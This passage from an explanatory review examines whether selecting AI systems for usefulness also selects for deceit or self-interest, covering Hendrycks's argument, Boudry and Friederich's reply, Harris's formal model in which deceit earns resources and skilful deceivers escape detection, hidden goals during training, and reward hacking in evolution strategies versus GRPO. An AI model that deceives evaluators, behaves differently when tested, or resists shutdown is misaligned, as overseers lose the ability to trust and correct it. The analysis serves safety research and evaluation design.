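| Clade score or own score, SWE-bench | Models, first agent, 800 tests | Timing of tests, parallel running | 56.7% or 53.3% |
| Evolving or hand-adapted improvement procedure, paper review | First agent, 100 rounds, criterion | Nothing major | 71% or 59%, not significant |
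| Evolving or fixed evaluator, DeepSWE | Model, first coder, tasks | 587 or 429 million tokens to find the best coder | 82.1% or 75.0% |
| No scores or ten-task scores, SWE-bench | Models, first agent | Number of edits, choice of final agent | 87.3% or 86.4% |

The case for judging agents by their descendants is the best supported of these, because the advantage appeared on two benchmarks with equal numbers of tests and the correlations offer a reason for it, though the advantage in final scores is small. The largest measured benefit of the evolving evaluator was in paper writing, where the outcome is hardest to verify. The SelfSearch researchers ran only one full search per model family, and they say further work should check how consistently the gains appear.

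A search can also combine the criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest letting an agent revise itself for several generations without scores, then testing only the result to decide whether to keep it. They have not yet tried this, but it would avoid most of the testing while still removing lineages that get worse.

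## Does selecting AI systems for usefulness also select for deceit or self-interest?

In the searches described so far, researchers chose the criterion and a program applied it. Outside the laboratory, developers build on some AI systems and abandon others, largely according to how useful companies, governments and the public find them. But the people who judge usefulness see only part of what a system does. A system may spread because it is useful, because it seems useful, or because its users can't easily stop using it.

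Some researchers see little danger that selection will make AI systems deceitful or self-interested. The essay *The Selfish Machine* quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun as saying that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems are going through natural selection now.

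### Competition as the selector

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Even AI models trained from scratch meet the second condition, because companies reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. "Fitness" here means how far a system spreads, whether by copying, imitation or continued use.

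Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no intention. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, can't plan, but it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. An AI system might spread because it persuades its owner that it is more useful than it is, or because a company has come to depend on it and can't switch it off. Gaining money and influence would also help a system spread, since they are useful for almost any task an owner might set.

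In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents usually act alike, but the second has more options, so it will tend to do better. If this made the second kind spread 5 per cent faster per generation, and it started as 1 per cent of all agents, it would make up half of them after about 94 generations. That would take most of a century at one generation a year, but less than an hour if AI systems modified themselves hundreds of times an hour, as Hendrycks imagines.

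This outcome can arise even if no developer wants it. If some companies build considerate agents, others can build less considerate ones and take their customers. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. In his view, if a manager has to pick the most competitive system or go out of business, competition determines the choice.

He also doubts that training can remove selfish behaviour from a flexible agent, because such an agent can behave well whenever someone is checking. Volkswagen's software, for example, lowered its cars' emissions when it detected an emissions test. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, yet both persist, partly because people inclined to them hold back when they might be caught.

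Hendrycks argues that the effect would be stronger if AI systems adapted quickly, varied widely and competed intensely, and that international cooperation could weaken it. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he cites the shift from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks, which people mostly cannot interpret. This shift is evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that selfish behaviour has spread.

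His definition of "selfish" is also very broad, and includes a system that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless, even if the system has no concept of humans. Many labour-saving machines would qualify, so it is easy to accept that successful AI systems will be selfish in this sense, but this doesn't imply that they will deceive people or resist control.

### Breeding is selection too

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, since dogs vary, inherit traits from their parents and leave different numbers of offspring. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. Belyaev's foxes became tamer for the same reason. Lewontin's conditions therefore don't determine which traits will spread, because that depends on who or what does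 the selecting.

In their view, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI systems will undergo natural selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his prediction of selfishness holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits. They add that AI development is far from typical Darwinian evolution, where small, undirected changes build up along separate lineages. Developers make large, planned changes and borrow from each other's products.

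Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. The self-modifying agents in the last section fit this definition because researchers set the rules by which the agents reproduced. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Selecting for one trait can change others (a correlated response), so controlling reproduction doesn't give a breeder control over every trait. A breeder can also select against a bad trait only after noticing it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems are opaque, but reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. One of their own examples weakens this reply, since breeding has often produced poisonous potatoes by accident. People soon find out when they eat a poisonous potato, but they may not notice a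 system that misbehaves only when unobserved, so it may go on spreading.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition need not make technology more dangerous. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines, regulators set standards, and accidents are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They say nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Safety was part of the selection criterion in these industries. Whether AI follows the same path depends on whether customers and regulators can recognise an unsafe system, which Boudry and Friederich accept is harder for a technology with so many uses.

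### Does deceit require a selfish motive?

Boudry and Friederich consider it close to circular to object that an intelligent system could work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. A system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, and the argument was supposed to explain where those aims come from. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if deceit and selfishness built up over many generations without the designers effectively selecting against them, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

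The charge of circularity is effective against the claim that selection for usefulness creates selfish aims, but less effective against the claim that it spreads deceptive behaviour, which doesn't need a motive. Ofria's organisms, which stopped copying themselves when tested, had no motives, and neither did the robots that evolved misleading light signals. In both cases, it was enough that the behaviour varied, that offspring inherited it, and that it improved the chance of being selected.

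Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could return if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and the copies varied and competed for computing time and money. The systems would then go feral, as domestic animals do when they escape and choose their own mates, and selection would favour those that resist being switched off. This might happen through an accidental release, or because someone deliberately set up a contest for survival. Escape alone would not bring back blind selection, however. Boudry and Friederich think that highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would again have a purpose, though not necessarily a human one.

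### A tree of self-designing programs

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized Hendrycks for offering a series of verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would use a formal model. In 2026, Harris built a formal model for AI systems that design their own successors.

The model is a tree that starts from one program. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities that depend only on its code, and no program appears twice. People decide how much computing power a program's descendants get, but they can't choose what it proposes. That amount of computing power is the program's fitness. In each generation, the model multiplies a program's share of the computers by its fitness and divides the result among its successors according to their probabilities.

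A program's own fitness does not determine its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The table shows the size of each lineage, starting from one unit.

| Generations | A's lineage | B's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

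Harris measures this by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a lineage grows per generation in the long run:

g = limit of (size of the lineage after s generations)^(1/s), as s grows

The exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B's descendants take over. This exponent is the theoretical counterpart of the clade score in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces.

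Nothing so far guarantees an improvement in fitness. If every program has exactly one successor, fitness can follow any sequence, including a steady fall to zero, because there are no alternatives to select between. Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a small probability, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that the tree can reach or approach.

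To see why, suppose the limit is 10 and η is 0.1. At least a tenth of any unlocked program's offspring are locked copies, so even an unlocked program with a fitness of 10 produces at most 9 unlocked offspring per generation. A locked copy with a fitness of 9.8 multiplies by 9.8 each generation. Locked copies with a fitness above 9.5 therefore outgrow everything else, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 10.

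A weaker condition, which requires only that some offspring be at least as fit as their parent, does not have this effect, and average fitness can fluctuate forever. If fitness has no upper limit, unfit programs can keep reappearing in large numbers even under η-locking.

Programs with high fitness may also not be valuable to people. Harris shows that if a program's expected value varies smoothly with its fitness and is bounded, the population's expected value converges to the value expected at maximum fitness. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, this convergence is no longer guaranteed, even when such programs make up a vanishing share of the population.

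### When deceit earns resources

Harris then splits fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution from real capability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

He assumes that each part has its own limit and that programs inherit the two parts independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Under η-locking, each part then converges to its maximum.

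For example, suppose total fitness is the sum of capability, which has a maximum of 10, and deceit, which has a maximum of 3. If the population's average fitness reaches 12.9, average capability must be at least 9.9 and average deceit at least 2.9, because neither can exceed its maximum to offset a shortfall in the other. A fully capable and honest system has a fitness of 10. If it and a system with a fitness of 13 start in equal numbers and copy themselves exactly, in proportion to their fitness, the honest system makes up about 7 per cent of their combined population after ten generations.

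In this model, selecting for usefulness produces deceptive systems as well as useful ones, because evaluators reward both traits without distinguishing between them.

The result doesn't depend much on adding the effects of the two traits. If full deceit instead raised fitness by 30 per cent, the best possible total would still be 13, and both traits would still go to their limits. A ceiling on the reward matters more. If evaluators give no system more than 10, an honest system with a capability of 10 ties with a deceptive one with a capability of 7. Selection then no longer favours deceit over honesty among the most capable systems, but it also no longer favours capability over deceit.

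Costs and detection can reverse the result. The table compares an honest system with a fully deceptive one under several made-up conditions.

| Condition | Honest system | Deceptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's assumptions | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Each unit of deceit costs half a unit of capability | 10 | 8.5 + 3 = 11.5 |
| Each unit of deceit costs two units of capability | 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Evaluators catch and delete 10% of deceptive systems per generation | 10 | 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 |
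| Evaluators catch and delete 30% | 10 | 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 |

In the second row, the population gets worse at its work while its fitness rises. In the last two rows, deceit stops being an advantage once evaluators catch more than 3 in 13 deceptive systems (about 23 per cent).

However, the chance of getting caught can also evolve. Suppose evaluators catch half of the clumsy deceivers and 5 per cent of the skilful ones. Clumsy deceivers then have an average fitness of 6.5, honest systems 10 and skilful deceivers 12.35. Detection therefore removes the clumsy deceivers but leaves the skilful ones, which are harder to catch.

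The assumption of independent inheritance is doubtful. A system that is better at planning and at predicting people is probably also better at misleading them. If so, selection for capability could increase the ability to deceive even when evaluators do not reward deceit. Having the ability would not make the system use it, but deceit would evolve more easily if evaluators later began to reward it by mistake.

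Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, merging of their code, and any response to what people do. Boudry and Friederich expect much borrowing between AI lineages, which could spread a successful trick quickly or let an honest lineage acquire a rival's skills without its deceit. More importantly, each program's fitness never changes in the model, while real evaluators may stop rewarding a trick once they discover it. The model therefore describes what happens if designers fail to respond, and Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks about whether designers will respond in time.

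### Would objective tests help?

Harris provisionally advises allotting resources by performance on a well-defined computational task instead of by human judgement. If no person's opinion affects reproduction, a system gains nothing by misleading people. He acknowledges that reward hacking would remain.

That is a serious limitation, given how often evolved programs have exploited automatic tests. The mathematics of Harris's formula stays the same if "exploiting the test" replaces "deceiving evaluators". If exploits can add at most 3 points on top of real capability, selection drives the added amount to 3.

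One practical advantage of automatic tests is that researchers can rerun them to trace and block an exploit, as Poudel and colleagues did. It is harder to learn why a person found a system convincing, and harder still to correct that tendency in everyone who judges the system.

But automatic tests don't prevent systems from behaving differently when tested, as Ofria's organisms did. Many valuable tasks also have no objective test, and AI reviewers, like those the Red Queen Gödel Machine used, don't provide one. Harris's advice is therefore most useful for work that a computer can check completely, where a system already has few chances to persuade anybody.

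### A criterion is not a goal

Much of the worry about self-interest is about a system's goals. A selection criterion determines which systems leave descendants, while a goal is what a system uses to choose its actions. Some evolved systems, such as Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, have no goals. A system that does have goals may not have the one its designer intended, because different goals can lead to the same actions during the test.

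Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people with high inclusive genetic fitness, which counts their own offspring and the extra offspring their help gives to relatives. Yet people rarely try to maximise copies of their genes. They want food, sex, friendship and many other things that used to go with reproduction, and some decide not to have children. Similarly, an AI system might acquire a goal that matched its training criterion only under training conditions. Hubinger and colleagues add that if such a system understood its situation, it might behave well during training so that nobody changed its goal. It would then have the hidden motive that Boudry and Friederich asked for, even if natural selection had not first favoured selfishness.

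Critics of the comparison reply that genetic fitness was never a target. Suppose a moth breeder lets 90 of 100 pale moths breed but only 60 of 100 dark ones. The pale moths are 1.5 times as fit, but the breeder is selecting for pale wings, and the 1.5 only measures how strongly. In nature, too, fitness only measures how strongly a trait is favoured, and the favoured trait can change. Dark peppered moths spread in England when factories blackened their surroundings, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner.

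On this view, natural selection gave people a mixture of desires, including one to care for children, and most people still act on them. An AI system selected consistently for one thing might then pursue it more reliably than people pursue reproduction.

Defenders of the comparison answer that old desires can lead to very different behaviour in new circumstances. A man could now have hundreds of children with little effort by donating to sperm banks, yet hardly anyone tries. Another difficulty, raised in the discussion of tailcalled's *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, is that evolution also produced bacteria and trees. Humans are a single, unusual case, so they are weak evidence about what selection generally does to goals.

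A constant criterion can still be unsafe, even though the critics are right that fitness measures the strength of selection. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The criterion never changed, but during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still tended to go to that corner. Training had rewarded going to the cheese and going to the upper right equally, so only a test that separated the two could show which one the mouse had learned.

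The same applies to self-interest. A system that keeps itself running because its task requires it behaves the same as one that does so for its own sake, until finishing the task requires shutting down. If no evaluation includes that situation, selection cannot favour one system over the other.

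## How well can a designer predict and steer what will evolve?

A designer can add a missing situation to the tests only after thinking of it, or after watching a run go wrong. Past runs are a useful guide only if evolution tends to repeat itself. Researchers can check this by running the same search many times with different random numbers.

### Replaying evolution

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" to ask whether evolution would turn out the same way twice. Bundy (2021), in *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, names three ingredients of the outcome: adaptation through selection, chance in the form of random variation, and history, which is what a population inherits from its past. To separate them, a researcher can evolve several populations independently, make copies of each, and let all the copies evolve in a new environment. In this made-up example, two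 populations have different pasts:

| Population | Score on arrival | Scores of three copies after evolving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9, 10, 11 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

Adaptation raises the average score by 7 points, from 4 to 11. Because of chance, copies of the same population finish up to a point above or below their own average. Population B starts 4 points ahead because of its history and finishes 2 points ahead.

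Wagenaar and Adami, in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, ran experiments with self-copying programs. Populations that had adapted to one environment adapted quickly to another, but their history still had a significant effect on their fitness. When the two environments were similar, adaptation was slower and history mattered more than when they were very different. In both cases, populations soon lost the ability to perform computations that the new environment did not reward. A designer who makes a small change to the criterion late in a search should therefore expect the candidates' history to affect their fitness, and should keep rewarding any old ability that still matters.

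Runs with the same start and the same criterion can produce quite different results. White and Adami, in *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation*, studied 501 populations of digital organisms in identical environments that allowed at least two ways of life. Organisms could copy themselves quickly, or they could exploit the environment's complexity, becoming complex and longer-lived but slower to copy themselves. An average over all the runs would describe neither type, so a useful forecast has to give the possible outcomes and how often each occurs.

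For example, 23 of 50 populations in Avida evolved the logic function EQU when all nine functions earned rewards. If each new run has a 46 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds is:

1 − 0.54^8 = 99%

The 46 per cent success rate is an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be from 33 to 60 per cent. Even at 33 per cent, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds. A designer who can recognise a success and run the search several times therefore doesn't need every run to turn out the same.

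Rare failures are harder to forecast. If an exploit appears in none of 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because an exploit with that rate would be absent from all 20 runs about 5 per cent of the time (0.86^20).

### Does anyone have to run the search to know the result?

According to a more general argument, nobody can know what a search will produce without running it. The argument rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a method could predict, for every possible artificial world, whether a given ability would ever evolve. For any program, one could then build a world that runs the program and makes the ability possible only if the program stops. One could tell from the forecast for that world whether the program stops. This would contradict Turing's proof, so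 the forecasting method cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a prediction method that works for every world, but a designer needs a forecast for only one. It also applies to worlds that run forever, whereas real searches stop after a fixed number of generations, so a designer can always find out what a search will evolve by running it. The theorem does not rule out a faster way to predict the result of a finite search, although researchers seldom know of one.

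A designer can make statistical forecasts by running a sample of searches. Twenty pilot runs are enough to estimate the odds of an outcome in the twenty-first, but not to tell which outcome will occur. These odds apply only to runs like the pilots. In the search for rules that discard parts of a language model's cache, one exploit appeared in round 1,264, so a pilot that ended after 1,000 rounds would have missed it. In the Kempner world, trips inland evolved much less often on small grids than on large ones, so pilots on small grids would have underestimated the odds for a large one.

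### Goals that share parts, and connections that cost something

Some valuable properties of a system, such as modularity, don't affect its score on a single test. A network is modular if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Changing one group then disturbs the others less, so a modular network may adapt faster when the task changes.

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that modular networks evolved when the goal kept changing but its parts stayed the same. In one task, a network receives eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The goal alternates between reporting whether both sides contain an object and reporting whether either side does. Both goals require recognising objects on each side and differ only in the last step, so a network with a separate module for each side can switch goals through a few mutations. Networks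 that evolved under a fixed goal were not modular and adapted more slowly.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modular networks without changing the goal. They added a cost for connections, equal to the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections in the network. The cost affected only a quarter of selection decisions, so that performance remained more important. They ran 50 searches with the cost and 50 without it, each for 25,000 generations, and measured modularity as:

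Q = share of connections inside modules − share expected in a random network

If connections were placed at random in a network with two equal modules, about half would fall inside a module. A Q of 0.42 then means 92 per cent of connections are inside modules, and a Q of 0.18 means 68 per cent are.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
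| Correct answers, median run | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues also mapped the best network they could find at each combination of cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed at every level of modularity, so selecting for performance alone gave modular networks no advantage. But the high-performing networks with the lowest cost were highly modular. Modularity was therefore a correlated response to selection for low cost, and a designer can produce that response on purpose.

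To produce modularity by changing goals, the designer has to know which parts the goals share and change the goals fast enough. A connection cost worked under a constant goal and produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their best. Combining the two produced more than either did alone. But the connection cost also increased modularity somewhat on a task that had no separate parts, so a network with modules has not necessarily found the real structure of its task.

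Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that penalizing network connections also led to hierarchical networks, in which modules contain smaller modules. Without the penalty, hierarchy did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical. Hierarchical networks adapted faster to new environments, even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

### Noise and trials in the real world

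Evolved behaviour often depends on details of a simulator that the real world lacks. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi proposed varying such details at random from trial to trial. If the grip of a simulated floor changes every time, a robot that relies on one exact value will score badly, and selection will favour robots that work across the range. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux later tested a few candidates on a physical robot during the search, used the results to estimate how well other candidates' behaviour would transfer, and selected for both the simulated score and this estimate.

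Floreano and Urzelai point out in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* that random variation requires the designer to know in advance what makes a solution fragile. Varying the floor's grip, for example, does not help a robot that depends on the exact delay of its motors. Real trials require less foresight, but they cover only the conditions in which they take place.

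Floreano and Urzelai instead evolved rules for learning. Each robot started its test with random connection strengths, and its inherited rules adjusted them every tenth of a second as it moved, so a lineage could not pass on connection strengths that exactly fitted the test. The robots scored only for time spent under a lit lamp, which they first had to turn on by driving to a black patch. The researchers report that robots with learning rules could solve more complex tasks than robots with fixed connections and coped better with changes that had not occurred during evolution.

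### When only the search method changes

Two searches can also use the same score and produce different abilities because they look for improvements differently. Recent work on language models directly compares two methods. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, a model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Gradient training then makes the above-average answers more likely. Evolution strategies instead test random changes to the model's parameters.

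Evolution strategies can improve a parent model even when none of its offspring beats it. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 altered copies per step. For much of the training, every copy scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving.

The explanation is that random alterations to billions of parameters all have nearly the same length, so they do about the same amount of general damage. Suppose the parent scores 70 and four copies score 50, 52, 54 and 56. The shared loss cancels when the program compares the copies with each other, and the differences still indicate which directions are better. Because the relative scores, Z, average zero, the update formula from the first section reduces to a covariance between the scores and the random alterations, ε:

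change in parameters = α × Cov(Z, ε)

This step has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation. With these settings, it is only about 9 per cent as long as an alteration, so the parent gains from the better direction and avoids most of the damage. When Dailey and colleagues used smaller alterations, more copies beat their parent, but training made less progress because noise hid the differences between copies. Combining all 30 copies also worked better than following only the best one.

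#### Skills gained

Researchers disagree about which method teaches a task better. Qiu and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on all seven models they tried. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolutionary program on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning won seven of eight comparisons. Two of the models appear in both studies:

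| Countdown accuracy | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 16.8% |
| Best reinforcement learning, Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 15.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 37.6% |

The two studies differ most on reinforcement learning, which did far better in the second study on both models. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, settings or testing may explain this. The evidence that evolution strategies are generally better at teaching a task is therefore weak, but both studies support the claim that they work.

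The methods differ more consistently in the range of problems a model can solve when it has many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one model solves the first of two problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second, while another solves the first 50 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. The first model is better on one try, averaging 45 per cent compared with 30. With 32 tries, the first model averages 50 per cent and the second 98.

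Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave both methods about the same amount of computation. They trained the first three models in the table on school mathematics and tested them on six tasks, and they trained and tested the fourth on harder mathematics.

| Model | One try: original | One try: GRPO | One try: evolution | 32 tries: original | 32 tries: GRPO | 32 tries: evolution |
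|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

GRPO did better than evolution strategies on one try with every model, but worse with 32 tries. Some of the gaps are very small, and the evolved 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on one try than the original. But *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, with evolution strategies usually doing better after two tries. Hayes works in the same laboratory as Qiu, but Ba's group is separate, so the agreement doesn't come from a single team. The usual explanation is that GRPO concentrates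 on answers that already succeed and makes rarer correct answers less likely.

Using evolution strategies and then GRPO gives mixed results. On the harder mathematics, this sequence reached 52.3 per cent with one try and 79.2 per cent with 32 tries. It left the Llama model at 76.5 per cent with 32 tries, below its starting score.

#### Skills lost

Abdi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Under evolution strategies, its Countdown score levelled off after about 200 steps, but its common-sense score kept falling, ending about 10 per cent below its best. Under GRPO, the common-sense score stayed stable. The researchers attribute this decline to the much larger changes that evolution strategies make to a model's parameters.

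Ba and colleagues dispute this explanation and attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. Their evolved models also moved over 40 times as far from the original as the GRPO models did. Yet for all three models trained on school mathematics, evolution strategies raised the average score with 32 tries on five other tasks, while GRPO lowered it. When they undid most of the small parameter changes, performance on the training task barely dropped, so most of the changes contributed little to it.

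Hoy and colleagues provide evidence that longer training makes a model forget more. In their four-task sequence, 100 evolutionary steps per task reduced general knowledge but left skill on the earlier tasks fairly stable. With 300 steps per task, the model lost much of that skill too. Hoy's and Abdi's groups both used only 200 training problems per task, which is consistent with the overfitting explanation but does not rule out others. A designer can at least stop when the score levels off and test the old skills during training.

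#### Exploits

Qiu and colleagues compared how evolution strategies and GRPO exploit a flawed score. They rewarded a model only for making its answers about as long as the shortest correct answer, so a short wrong answer scored as well as a short right one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced a few nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger penalty stopped this. Models trained with evolution strategies never produced nonsense, even without a penalty. Their scores also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.008, compared with at least 0.038 for GRPO.

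Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour a whole neighbourhood of similar models, so an exploit that needs precise parameter values would fail in most of them. This effect, known as survival of the flattest, would protect only against narrow exploits, because an exploit that tolerates small changes to the model would gain the same advantage as a robust honest solution. One conciseness task is too little evidence to call evolution strategies safe from exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that the severity of reward hacking depends on which behaviours a method can reach, where the evaluator makes mistakes, and how much searching the budget allows, but it relies on a numerical illustration, not new experiments with language models.

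Small choices within a method can also change the result. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search with right-or-wrong scoring that collapsed with only two altered copies per step. It recovered when the researchers stopped converting the scores to relative scores. In a different setup, Ba and colleagues found that the same conversion improved training. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, changed how an evolutionary method estimates each update and got significantly better results in 11 of 14 settings with the same computing time. Any comparison of "evolution" with "reinforcement learning" therefore compares particular versions of each.

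### Planning a search for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants to evolve the controller of a warehouse robot in simulation. The designer first writes down the ability the robot needs, including the conditions and the required success rate. The robot should fetch a named box from any shelf, in a layout it has never encountered, and deliver it undamaged within three minutes in at least 95 per cent of trials. The evidence for this step comes from cases where researchers noticed only afterwards what their score had left out, like the towers that "jumped" without leaving the ground, but no experiment has compared searches with and without a written statement of the ability.

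The first idea for a score might be the number of deliveries per hour. Before running anything, the designer lists cheaper ways to earn it:

| Cheaper way to score | Change to the test |
|---|---|
| Fetch only the nearest boxes | Assign boxes at random |
| Carry one box back and forth over the delivery line | Count each box once |
| Throw boxes | Give no credit for a box that hits anything hard |
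| Memorise the layout | Create a new layout for each trial |
| Rely on the simulator's exact wheel grip | Vary the grip between trials |

Repairs like these have often worked. Random ordering, for example, stopped networks from eating every second object. But a list of problems made in advance will miss some exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes an AI critic that checked each experiment's setup for known problems. Exploits were still common. One program redefined what the length of a list meant. Users succeeded by running a short exploratory search, finding the exploits it produced, and starting again with a better scoring rule.

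A language model can also help look for exploits. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested a method called GEPA, in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise its score, so any exploit it finds is written in plain words. The models seemed to avoid suggesting exploits until the researchers asked for them. GEPA also tended to score lower than reinforcement learning, which used 20 to 160 times as many model calls. Failing to find an exploit with GEPA is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

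Next, the designer chooses which pressures to test and changes one at a time. Testing two pressures, such as a penalty on connections and layouts that change every few generations, takes four versions of the search: one with neither pressure, two with one pressure each, and one with both. This step has good experimental support, because Clune and colleagues used such comparisons to separate the effects of connection penalties and changing goals. The simulated eye study changed two pressures at once, so it could not separate their effects.

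Each version then needs enough runs to distinguish an effect from luck. Suppose 2 of 5 runs succeed with fixed layouts and 4 of 5 with changing ones. If the layouts made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about half the time. With 8 and 15 successes out of 20, a gap at least that large would occur about 5 per cent of the time. Similar runs can also settle into different ways of life, as the 501 replicate populations did, so the designer should record what each robot does as well as its score.

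The designer then puts the best controllers through tests that played no part in selection, with new layouts, heavier boxes, worn wheels and, if possible, a real robot. If a controller completes 59 such trials without a failure, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time in those conditions, since 0.95^59 is just under 5 per cent. This calculation works only if the designer chose the controller beforehand, because trying 20 controllers and reporting the one that passed would make a lucky pass much more likely. Held-out tests are important because evolved programs have often passed every training case and failed on new ones. The tests should also include new opportunities to cheat. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used an evolutionary method to choose a reward defined by 12 numbers, then tested it on a new task and against an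 exploit that had not been available during selection.

Finally, the designer disables one part of the controller at a time to learn how it works. The evidence for this step comes from individual cases. Holding cells constant in Thompson's circuit identified which parts mattered but did not fully explain how they worked. Reading the evolved cache policies exposed the missing step immediately. If covering the warehouse robot's camera makes no difference to its deliveries, the robot may be finding shelves by counting the turns of its wheels. If so, it would get lost whenever a wheel slipped, so the designer would add slipping wheels to the selection tests and rerun the search.
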